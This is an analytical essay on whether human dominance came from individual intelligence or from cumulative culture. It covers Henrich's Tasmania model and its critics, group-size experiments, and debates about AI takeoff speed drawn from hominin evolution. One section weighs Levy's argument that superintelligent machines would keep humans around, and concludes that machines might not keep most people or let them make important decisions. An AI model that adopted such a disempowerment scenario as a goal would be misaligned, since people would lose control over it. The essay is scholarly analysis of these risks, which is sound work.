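A more general problem with these stories is that disasters are memorable, and nobody has counted the explorers who survived. A case from Greenland avoids some of these difficulties. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of the northwest, and by custom the survivors buried their possessions with them. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), and that their snow houses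 lacked the long entrance that keeps heat in. The Polar Inuit couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish in their own streams. They remembered that the tools had existed but couldn't recreate them. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with all of these things. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population began to grow.

These people had grown up in the Arctic, knew what they were missing and had 40 years to reinvent it. They took up the tools quickly, so it is unlikely that they had stopped needing them.

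### Cognitive niche and cultural niche

The rival account gives more of the credit to reasoning. Pinker (2010) argues in *The cognitive niche* that animals and plants defend themselves with speed, armour and poison, and can improve these defences only over many generations. By reasoning about causes, people can work out a trap or a way of removing a poison within a lifetime, so their prey can't keep up. Pinker calls this way of making a living the *cognitive niche*, a phrase he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

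His main example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth, lit a slow-burning crust from old termite nests to smoke the animal out, and blocked the other exits when they saw smoke rising from them. After they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in a vine and pushed and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened at the surface. They dug where they heard the noise and found the armadillo.

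The vine may have been invented on the spot, but the termite crust almost certainly wasn't, and Pinker says that some of the reasoning came from earlier generations. He also thinks that know-how, cooperation and language evolved together, each making the others more valuable. Both sides therefore agree that people reason and learn from one another, but they disagree about how much difference each makes.

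Supporters of the cognitive niche usually treat social learning as a way to share the effort of discovery, since one person can work something out and everyone else can easily learn it. Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying would not by itself make a population any better adapted. Suppose that working out what suits the local conditions is worth 10 points, but the time and mistakes involved take away 2, leaving a person 8 points better off. A copier avoids that loss and gets the full 10 points if the copied behaviour still suits the conditions. While copiers are rare, they average more than 8, so copying spreads. But then more of them are copying other copiers, whose information is older and more often out of date. Copying stops spreading when it works only 80% of the time, because copiers then also average 8 points, the same as everyone would have had without copying.

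Copying must therefore do more than save effort. Boyd and colleagues suggest that it lets people work things out for themselves when the evidence is clear and rely on others when it isn't. It also lets each generation start with the previous generation's best bow, and improving a bow slightly is much easier than designing one from nothing. People can also copy whoever is most successful, which can spread a good technique even if nobody knows why it works.

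If reasoning rather than inherited knowledge produced the techniques, at least some of their users should be able to explain them. Women in Fiji follow taboos against eating certain toxic fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, but they give quite different explanations for the taboos. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* takes another example, bitter manioc, from Henrich. The root contains cyanide, and long leaching and toasting make it edible. Individual reasoning would tend to make things worse here, because a cook who cut the process short would notice nothing wrong, even though amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years.

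But a lack of understanding now doesn't show that there was none at the start. In 1824 a Greenland hunter called Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down his paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied him badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude rudders below the waterline, where they turned out to work as keels. Over the next 50 years others improved the design. Much of this progress came from accident and copying, but it began with Reimer, who understood his problem and tried to solve it.

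### Henrich's model of Tasmania

If a community holds its knowledge collectively, a small one might lose some of it. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and their toolkit had about two dozen items. Mainlanders across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers and sewn canoes. Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians had lost some of the tools they once had. One site had a bone tool for every three stone ones 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago it had one for every 15, and after about 3,500 years ago it had none.

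Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen to people as intelligent as any others. In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most fall short, and the most common result is worse than the expert's by α. Results vary because learners misunderstand, experiment and get lucky, and β measures the spread. A few learners surpass the expert.

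Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. Its average is higher than its most common value by εβ, where ε is about 0.577. The expected best result among *N* people is higher than the average by β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

So the old generation's expert is β ln *N* above its average. The new generation's average is below that expert by α, less the εβ that the long tail gives back. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore

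Δz = −α + β(ε + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens when ln *N* = α/β − ε. The break-even number of learners is

*N*\* = e^(α/β − ε).

For a skill with α/β = 7, the break-even number is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With fewer, the best learner doesn't make up for what the rest lose, and the skill decays. A higher α/β means a skill is harder to copy, and each extra unit multiplies the break-even number by about 2.7. The table also shows the change per generation, in units of β, for the two population sizes Henrich uses as an illustration.

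| α/β | Break-even number of learners | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

In Henrich's model, when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, easier skills keep improving, though more slowly, while a skill with α/β = 8 gets worse. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools got slightly finer while bone tools disappeared. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners, leaving out children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different skills.

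Because the effect of population size is logarithmic, doubling the population adds only 0.69β to the change in each generation. Reducing the loss in copying by one β has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7, so a group that copied much more accurately could keep difficult skills with far fewer members.

### Objections to the model

Archaeologists disagree about what the Tasmanians lost. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, say that bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After Tasmanians gave up bone points, they still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If the model is right, they should have stopped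 making these first.

Fish bones also disappear from the Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Henrich counts fishing among the skills they probably lost, but he acknowledges a proposal that the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. He thinks that would be just as puzzling, since other people on cold coasts depended on fish.

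The anthropologist Dwight Read, one of the first critics, argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for the way they lived. On this view, they made fewer tools because they needed fewer, not because they forgot how to make them. Henrich answers such arguments by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is colder, and people there ate much the same foods, but they had bows, nets, harpoons and barbed spears, and used a 14-step procedure to make one type of arrow. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison can't settle the matter, because a harsher climate also gives people a reason to make better tools. The contrast with southern Australia supports Henrich better, because the climate there is no harsher than Tasmania's and the toolkit was far larger.

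Critics also doubt the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Vaesen and colleagues cite fieldwork in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or copied whatever was most common, population size and skill were not linked. Henrich had anticipated the objection about parents. In his model, if people copy the best person only part of the time, skill changes more slowly but the break-even number stays the same. His answer holds if people give some extra attention to experts, which seems likely for a skill like making bows, where anyone can see whose arrows fly furthest.

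Vaesen objects in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill is distributed. Under the model's Gumbel curve, going from 1,000 learners to 4,000 raises the best learner's lead over the average by about 1.1 standard deviations. Under an ordinary bell curve, it raises the lead by only about 0.4, so losing three quarters of the population would do much less harm. Henrich also calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) instead defined complexity by how far the parts of a technique depend on one another, they found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population mattered much less.

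Vaesen and colleagues found eight statistical studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two supported an effect of population, one on 10 groups in Oceania and one on 45 small-scale food-producing groups. The other six didn't, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk, meaning how likely people are to run out of food. Farmers and hunter-gatherers seem to differ. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, risk is the better predictor among hunter-gatherers.

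These tests are weaker than the score of six to two suggests. The model's *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, and hunter-gatherers swap ideas with their neighbours, so the population of a single group can be a poor measure of it. Some of the samples are small, and an effect that grows with the logarithm of population is hard to detect. Even so, Tasmania is not a proven case of a people losing skills because there were too few of them. The Polar Inuit's loss of skills is better documented, and it happened because the people who had those skills died suddenly.

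### Experiments on group size

Laboratory experiments can vary the size of a group and hold everything else constant. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people play a computer game in which they could make simple arrowheads or complicated fishing nets. Players saw how to make both at the start and could later look at what others in their group had made. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often, and were more likely to retain both skills.

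Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) ran chains of ten "generations", in which each person learned to use image-editing software from either one or five people in the generation before. Skill improved steadily across generations only when each person had five teachers. By the end, the worst performer with five teachers was better than the best with one.

Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) got a different result with paper aeroplanes. They had 543 people make planes after looking at one, two or four from the previous generation. Planes flew further over the generations only in the chains where people saw a single plane. People who saw more had better designs available but seem to have been unable to take them all in and pick out the best. They might have done better with more time or a teacher. The group-size effect therefore depends on learners being able to tell which example is worth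 copying, which takes some intelligence.

*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) comes closest to testing the two niches against each other. People made virtual artefacts alone or in groups where some of the other players were computer programs. Reasoning was important in producing innovations, as Pinker would expect. But groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time, and large groups that were only partly connected did best. Partial connection probably helps because separate groups try different things before they compare results.

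These experiments last hours at most and involve groups smaller than a school class, so they can't confirm a break-even population of several hundred. They do show that the mechanism can work and that it needs both reasoning and other people.

### Levy's argument about machines

Levy uses the cultural niche to argue that people have less to fear from very intelligent machines than Bostrom and others think. He attributes human success to cumulative culture, and argues that intelligence was necessary but nowhere near sufficient. He calls the opposite view the "Martian model", after the novel and film in which a stranded astronaut survives on Mars by working everything out for himself. He thinks this model makes the danger from machines look more obvious than it is.

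The Polar Inuit case strongly supports Levy's claim that ingenuity alone is insufficient, though not every explorer's case does. But Levy goes too far in saying that the problem-solving a clever human brain makes possible isn't very much more impressive than a gorilla's or a baboon's. Young children working alone could open a puzzle box that nearly every chimpanzee failed to open.

Levy infers from this that a machine more intelligent than people might still not be able to outcompete them. He considers two ways it could outcompete them. A machine could lack the biases that make individual people poor judges of evidence, and so need others less to correct it. Levy replies that some biases may be useful in a group. Two scientists who each favour their own theory will search hard for faults in the other's, and may find more than two impartial scientists would. He adds that any mind needs shortcuts,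 because an unlimited number of things could bear on even a small decision, such as where to eat dinner.

A machine could also read what people have written down. Levy accepts that this would give it most of human culture on top of its greater intelligence, but thinks the advantage would last only if the world stopped changing. Otherwise, old knowledge would go out of date and somebody would have to produce more.

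This reply is weak, because a machine could read the new knowledge too. Levy considers this in a note and answers that machines would then need people to keep producing it. But they would need people only until they could produce it themselves, and Levy sees no obstacle in principle to machines having a cumulative culture of their own. He expects that their greater intelligence would then put them ahead of present-day people.

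He is probably right about that. Machines might even be unusually good at it, since one program can copy another exactly, which would remove the loss α in Henrich's model. But exact copying would also remove the spread β that produces improvements, so the machines would still have to try different things.

Levy's optimism therefore rests on the last step of his argument, about diversity. Groups reason better when their members start from different assumptions, and groups that think alike drift towards extremes. Machines would thus have a reason to keep people around as a source of different ideas, in conditions good enough for them to do research. Machines might be able to simulate this variety, but Levy thinks it could be more efficient to use what already exists.

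There is good evidence that diversity is useful. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, populations that innovate separately and then come into contact combine their ideas into new ones that neither had. But for this to be a reason to keep people, they would have to be a better source of diversity than anything the machines could make. Derex and Boyd's result suggests that machines could easily create diversity by keeping groups of machines apart for a while and then letting them share their ideas. People also need land, food and energy that the machines might want for something else. Even if human ideas were worth these resources, a few thousand researchers might supply most of the benefit. Levy's argument is not a reason for machines to keep eight billion people, or to let any of them make the important decisions.

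Someone may also have a reason to value people and still not act on it. Burke had an excellent reason to value the Yandruwandha, who knew how to live at Cooper Creek when he didn't, but he drove some of them away.

Levy also argues that people could keep up by adopting what the machines invent, since inventions often spread even between enemies. The Polar Inuit took up the kayak as soon as they saw it, but they were able to paddle one and learn to build one. People might not be able to use or build what the machines invent, and the machines might not share it.

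Levy doesn't claim to have proved much. He allows that machines might manage without culture, might simulate diversity well enough, or might develop a culture that does people more harm than good. He also notes that machines less intelligent than people could end up controlling people's fate, and asks the reader to imagine being in the power of a toddler. He does establish the useful point that greater intelligence doesn't lead automatically to greater power, but his argument gives people little reason to feel safe once machines have culture too.

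### What culture needs from a brain

The usual reply to the cultural niche argument is that culture needed a brain able to carry it. Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, but the difference in their knowledge mattered enormously. When psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes, the chimpanzees had an upbringing similar to children's but a different brain, and they never acquired more than a fraction of what the children did. Each comparison holds one cause constant and varies the other. Both causes are essential, so it makes little sense to ask which of them explains human dominance as a whole.

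We can't separate ingenuity from inherited knowledge by the order in which they developed either. Boyd and colleagues think that once valuable knowledge could be learned from others, evolution favoured bigger brains that could store and use it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that social changes came first, with wide networks of cooperating hunter-gatherers creating the conditions in which teaching and accurate copying evolved. Either way, the modern human brain is partly a product of culture.

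The premise that superior cognition explains human dominance is therefore true only in the sense that human brains can absorb a large stock of knowledge, use it and occasionally add to it. People did not get where they are by individually outthinking everything else, and nobody could have done that in the Arctic. Proponents of the second species argument can accept this version of the premise, but they then have to show that a machine would have access to what people know and some way of testing new ideas in the world, as well as intelligence.

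Access may be the easier of the two. Amundsen's crew took two winters to learn what they needed from the Netsilik. If one of Franklin's men could have copied a hunter's skills in an afternoon and passed them on intact to the other 128, the expedition might have ended differently. Computers can pass on at least some of what they have learned in this way. This leaves open whether today's language models have really inherited human culture, and whether the huge gain that came with culture can happen only once.

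But reading may not be enough. Levy points out that some knowledge may exist only as bodily skill, so a machine would need a suitable body to acquire it. Franklin's ships had an extensive library, but nobody aboard learned to catch seals from it. Testing also takes time. A machine that thinks fast could design a hundred snow houses in an hour, but it would need a whole winter to find out which ones last until spring, unless it already knew enough about snow to simulate the results.

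## From ape to human: how quickly ability rose and whether the rise could be repeated

Culture needs a brain that can absorb it, and the human lineage acquired one quickly by evolutionary standards. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, about a tenth of the time since the dinosaurs died out. Some writers on AI conclude that machines could also improve suddenly once they reach a certain level. Others think human ability rose quickly for reasons specific to evolution, or that the most important steps can happen only once. The dispute matters most for the strong conclusion that a single machine could take complete control, because that machine would have to outpace all its rivals.

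### Brains and tools

*Hominins* are the members of the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Their brains roughly tripled in volume over about three million years.

| Species | When it lived | Brain volume (cm³) | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 400 | sticks, stone hammers |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million years ago | 450 | perhaps simple stone flakes |
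| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.5 million years ago | 600 | sharp flakes struck from cobbles |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | 800 at first, over 1,000 later | handaxes |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–200,000 years ago | 1,200 | finer handaxes, probably spears |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to today | 1,350 | stone points on handles, much later ploughs and computers |

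The volumes are rough averages, some from only a few skulls, and the species don't form a single line of descent. Lucy, the best-known *Australopithecus*, lived about 3.2 million years ago. If a generation lasts 25 years, about 116,000 generations separate her from the first *Homo sapiens*, and brain volume grew by an average of about 0.001% per generation.

Tools changed much less steadily than brains. *Homo erectus* was making handaxes 1.7 million years ago, and hominins were still making recognisable versions more than a million years later. Brains also did not grow in every hominin lineage. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago with a brain of roughly 500 cm³. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, made stone tools until about 50,000 years ago with a brain little larger than a chimpanzee's.

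The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain is much less unusual than its size suggests, because it has about as many neurons as we would expect of a primate brain that large. She and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue into a uniform liquid, stained the cell nuclei and counted a sample. In 2009 they reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, which is roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee has. In primates the number of neurons rises in proportion to brain size, and by that rule a 1.5-kilogram primate brain should have about 93 billion. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only about 12 billion, because rodents' neurons get larger as their brains do.

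This makes it more plausible that evolution got from ape to human partly by adding more of the same tissue. It doesn't show that the extra tissue was enough, since a count of neurons leaves out how they connect. The total number of neurons also isn't a good guide to intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement.

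### What brain growth suggests about better algorithms

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the hominin record to ask whether each improvement in thinking took more natural selection than the last. If every step had taken ten times as much selection as the one before, a machine trying to improve itself would probably stall early. If each step took about as much as the last, self-improvement could be explosive. Natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as brains improved, but a machine that improves its own mind also gets better at making further improvements. Progress that is steady under constant effort would then speed up like compound interest.

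Yudkowsky thinks brain size explains little of the difference between humans and their ancestors. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he argues that if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would have produced one much sooner. He concludes that most of the improvement was in the brain's *algorithms*, the ways it processes information. This inference isn't safe, because a larger brain needs more food, a wider birth canal and a longer childhood, and any of these could have delayed the evolution of larger brains even if more of the same tissue would have been useful.

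Yudkowsky argues from the brain's energy use that hominins had not reached the point where more thinking would bring little further benefit. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking would bring little further benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But cheaper light can also lead people to light so many more rooms that they spend more in total, which economists call the *Jevons paradox*. Hominin brains grew while, on Yudkowsky's account, their algorithms were improving, so he concludes that the improvements made extra brain tissue more valuable.

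The conclusion follows only if energy was about equally hard for hominins to obtain throughout. They began to eat more meat and eventually learned to cook, and the extra food could have supported a larger brain even if each gram of it was no more useful than before. The small brains of *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* are a further complication, because in their circumstances the benefits of a large brain evidently didn't justify the energy it needed.

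Yudkowsky's modest claim about hardware is better supported. Going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the idea that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. He adds that the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people ever, did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size. But a brain 25% larger than average does not automatically produce superintelligence, since some people have brains that large and are not superintelligent.

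Better algorithms and extra hardware can each make the other more useful. Yudkowsky thinks this might allow an AI to take off simply because someone ran it on far more computers, but he sees very little way to estimate how likely that is.

### Whether further improvements became harder

About 1.3 million years passed between Lucy and the early *Homo erectus* of the table, and about 1.6 million between early *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky points out that the second stretch clearly did not take ten times as long as the first, and he describes brain growth over time as linear or somewhat faster. Whether growth sped up depends on the measure. In the table, brain volume rose by 350 cm³ in the first stretch and 550 cm³ in the second, but the percentage increase fell slightly, from 78% to 69%. Neither measure fits a steep rise in difficulty, but this is weak evidence because brain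 volume is a poor measure of ability.

He also argues that if improvement had become much harder, other species should have had time to catch up. None of the millions of poisonous species, for example, has a poison so good that it has driven out the rest. If full grammar had been much harder to evolve than simple strings of words, chimpanzees should have started using strings of words while hominins were still evolving grammar. This assumes that chimpanzees were under similar selection for language. If they weren't, they would have fallen far behind however hard improvement was.

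Selection on brains may also have intensified. Once hominins relied on intelligence to survive, differences in intelligence would have had more effect on who survived, so far more selection on brains could have occurred in a later million years than in an earlier million. Ability could then have risen steadily even if the same amount of selection produced smaller and smaller gains.

Yudkowsky argues from genetics that the evolution of the brain would have almost stopped if each new improvement had brought far less benefit than the last. If carriers of a mutation have on average 1 + *s* surviving offspring for every one that others have, the mutation has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. The spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875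 generations, or about 22,000 years. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance is only 0.2% and the spread takes about 650,000 years.

This sets a minimum for how much greater intelligence helped hominins reproduce, which isn't the same as how much better it made them at thinking. A hominin only slightly cleverer than its rivals might have gained a large reproductive advantage, such as more mates. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could work like this and that a machine working on a biology problem would get no such bonus for being slightly better, but he treats the effect as a small correction. The correction could be large, since many researchers think that competition and alliances within groups drove much of the growth in hominin brains.

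### The bias from being the observers

Intelligence has to evolve on a planet before anyone there can study how it happened. So even if its evolution were extremely unlikely, people would still find that it had happened on their own planet.

Yudkowsky draws on a 2012 analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If a huge crowd of people each had five hours to pick five locks, and one lock took ten hours on average and another took a hundred, almost everyone would fail. The few who succeeded would have spent about as long on the hundred-hour lock as on the ten-hour one, because anyone who was slow at either would have run out of time. Likewise, if evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps, we should expect them to be scattered fairly evenly over the history of life, and we could learn little about how hard each step was from how long it took.

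The change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* probably didn't include a very unlikely ("hard") step, because it happened too quickly. If there were five hard steps in 4.5 billion years, the chance that a particular one took three million years or less is only about 0.3%. So this change was probably about as easy for evolution as it looks. Yudkowsky allows that there may have been a hard step earlier, on the way to *Australopithecus*. Apes had existed for about 20 million years by then, and only one lineage went on to develop language, which would fit an unlikely early step followed by easy progress.

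A step that was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. Animals almost never evolve freely rotating wheels, because selection can't work towards a design whose early versions are useless, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel. Yudkowsky therefore expects engineers to find each stage of building a mind no harder than evolution did. He would be astonished if they took 80 years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years over the first stage and less than two million over the second. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, as human and chimpanzee brains share nearly all their architecture.

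AI developers have not produced abilities in the order evolution did. Their programs write essays and prove theorems, but no robot can yet move through a wood as well as a squirrel. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he wrote that, if progress turned out to be slow after the *Homo erectus* level, he would assume that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like it. The order in which evolution produced abilities, and the time it took between stages, are therefore poor guides to the order and speed of engineers' progress.

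### Hanson's opposing view

Yudkowsky had already argued about much of this in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson attributes the human advantage over chimpanzees largely to people's ability to share innovations. He also expects intelligence to consist of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge rather than rest on a few deep insights. If so, a single project would be unlikely to find a trick that put it far ahead of the rest of the world.

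Hanson treats the arrival of humans as one of several times that growth sped up. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Farming made growth nearly 300 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. A similar jump from today's rate would produce an economy that doubled every three weeks to three months. In Hanson's account, a whole economy of competing people and machines would produce this jump.

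Yudkowsky replies that whether a leader pulls away from its rivals depends on whether they can share improvements. At the time, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import hominin genes, so they fell further behind. An AI project whose improvements worked only in its own program might leave its rivals behind in the same way. If AIs could trade improvements, the ones behind could keep up more easily, as countries do.

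So far AI projects have been much more like countries. Researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one. But this could change if a leading company thought a short lead was worth protecting and kept more of its work secret.

### What evolution was selecting for

By 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had become the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, though his version of gradual would seem very fast to most people. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual rate of recent decades. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

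In the essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano accepted that humans had become powerful very suddenly and explained this by what evolution had been selecting for. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or adding to a culture, so selection did little to improve these abilities. Simple changes to a chimpanzee's brain might therefore have improved them enormously. Once these abilities began to affect survival, they could improve fast.

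Christiano thinks AI is unlikely to improve as suddenly as humans did, because developers will be trying to make it useful the whole time and will pick up the simple improvements along the way. On this view, AI development is like a company that has spent decades making its cars faster and is unlikely to double their speed next year. Human evolution was more like that company suddenly wanting its cars to float, in which case it could probably make huge progress in a month.

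He adds that evolution acts mainly on individuals, whereas much of the benefit of intelligence goes to groups. Someone who passes knowledge on to the next generation may help everyone for centuries but gain little from it. So selection for culture could have been weak even in a species that culture would eventually make dominant.

One reader argued for a fast takeoff without relying on chimpanzees, noting that von Neumann's brain was about the same size as anyone else's, yet he was far better than most people at inventing things. Christiano replied that his explanation still applies, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

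### Ngo's test and Shah's objections

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) broke Christiano's argument into two claims. He gave a 50% probability to the claim that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If the argument requires both claims to be true and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of working. When a reader asked why he had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, Ngo replied that so far into a chain of argument, he had little confidence that he was still asking the right questions.

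To answer the first question, Ngo considered why no other animal has language or anything close to human culture, and gave rough probabilities for which explanation matters most:

- Culture is not very useful to an animal without roughly human levels of general thinking and social skill (40%).
- It would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly (45%).
- It is too complex for such an animal to acquire (15%).

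Only the explanation about selection fits Christiano's argument well. Language is useless to the first animal that has it, because it has nobody to talk to, and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo doubts that these obstacles are enough, because animals have evolved other kinds of generosity, often starting with close relatives. But he finds it quite plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

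His doubts about developers are easier to check against history. Many AI researchers lost interest in neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised a simple kind in *Perceptrons* (1969), yet neural networks are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. Computers get faster while a good idea goes unnoticed, so it may produce a much bigger jump when it is finally used than it would have earlier. Developers also train a neural network on a task that is easy to score and hope the skills it learns will be useful elsewhere, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-3. They don't design its abilities directly, so they could miss an important one for much the same reason that evolution did.

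Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that Ngo had asked the wrong questions. He argued that there must have been fairly simple changes that made apes better at culture, because otherwise humans wouldn't have evolved. Christiano's argument requires developers to select for the right thing, but they don't have to be cleverer than evolution. Shah compared evolution to a physics student who later takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually quickly. Anyone who tracked only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, but it would be odd to call the earlier neglect of algebra an oversight, because the student was trying to learn physics.

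Ngo replied that evolution can count as bad at producing fitness, since culture eventually increased human fitness greatly. To separate the two views better, he proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting their progress to be about as abrupt.

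Shah makes the stronger case about what Christiano meant, but Ngo's example of the monkeys shows why that doesn't settle the speed of takeoff. A breeder can choose the most promising monkeys only if the early steps towards civilisation are visible. If a monkey two steps from culture looks no more promising than one ten steps away, even a breeder with the right goal will see no progress for a long time and then a sudden change.

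### Transmission fidelity

The idea that culture is useless until an animal reaches a certain level has some mathematics behind it. Suppose one person teaches another, who teaches another, until someone gets it wrong. If each learner copies the skill correctly with probability *p* (the transmission fidelity) and the expected number of links in the chain is *L*, including the one that fails, then

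*L* = 1 + *pL*, so *L* = 1/(1 − *p*).

The chain always has a first link, and with probability *p*, the fidelity of copying, it continues from there as if starting again. At a fidelity of 90% the chain lasts 10 links on average, and at 95% it lasts 20. Ngo uses this example to show that a small improvement in copying can double how long a skill survives. In 2012 Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland simulated whole populations and found that culture builds up much faster as fidelity rises.

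Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, whatever the starting rate, so the formula alone has no threshold. A threshold appears once skills lead to other skills. Suppose each skill in a community leads to an average of 0.07 new ones per generation.

| Transmission fidelity | Expected links in the chain | Change in the stock of skills per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | −13% |
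| 90% | 10 | −3% |
| 95% | 20 | +2% |
| 99% | 100 | +6% |

A community with 90% copying fidelity loses skills faster than it replaces them, so it stays poor in culture however long it lasts. At 95%, its stock of skills doubles about every 35 generations, or 900 years. Its members are only slightly better at copying, and an observer comparing individuals would hardly notice the difference.

Ngo's readers pointed out that some skills are easier to teach than others. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to teach than building a house. A community would therefore reach the threshold for some skills long before others, and its culture as a whole would grow more smoothly than the table suggests. This objection is weaker if the hard skills depend on the easy ones.

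A threshold like this can exist even if evolution neglected nothing, so it could surprise a developer who had always selected for usefulness. Computers already copy files almost perfectly, so machines can't make this particular jump, but they might make a similar one in long tasks. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will make its first mistake after about 10 steps on average, and one that gets 95% right will make it after about 20. If the AI can also notice and repair its mistakes, a small gain in reliability could turn a program that needs constant help into one that can work alone for weeks.

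### Steps that can happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and modern humans can't recur, because it comes from two abilities that other animals lack entirely. Humans acquired symbolic language, which lets them represent and develop complex ideas, and they began to improve on their ancestors' technology. A more intelligent machine could have better physics or use more energy, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

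Both steps also came much later than the split from chimpanzees. The earliest humans probably had about the same potential to learn science as people do now, but nobody could teach it to them. Vinding concludes that human ability rose mostly through interactions between people, and that those who attribute the rise to changes inside the brain will expect too much from a clever change to a single machine.

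He also doubts that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. He quotes Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't understand anything abstract. People can understand abstractions, and they already know a good deal about minds in general. The technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a computer built around a star, since people already know from physics that there are limits on how much it could do.

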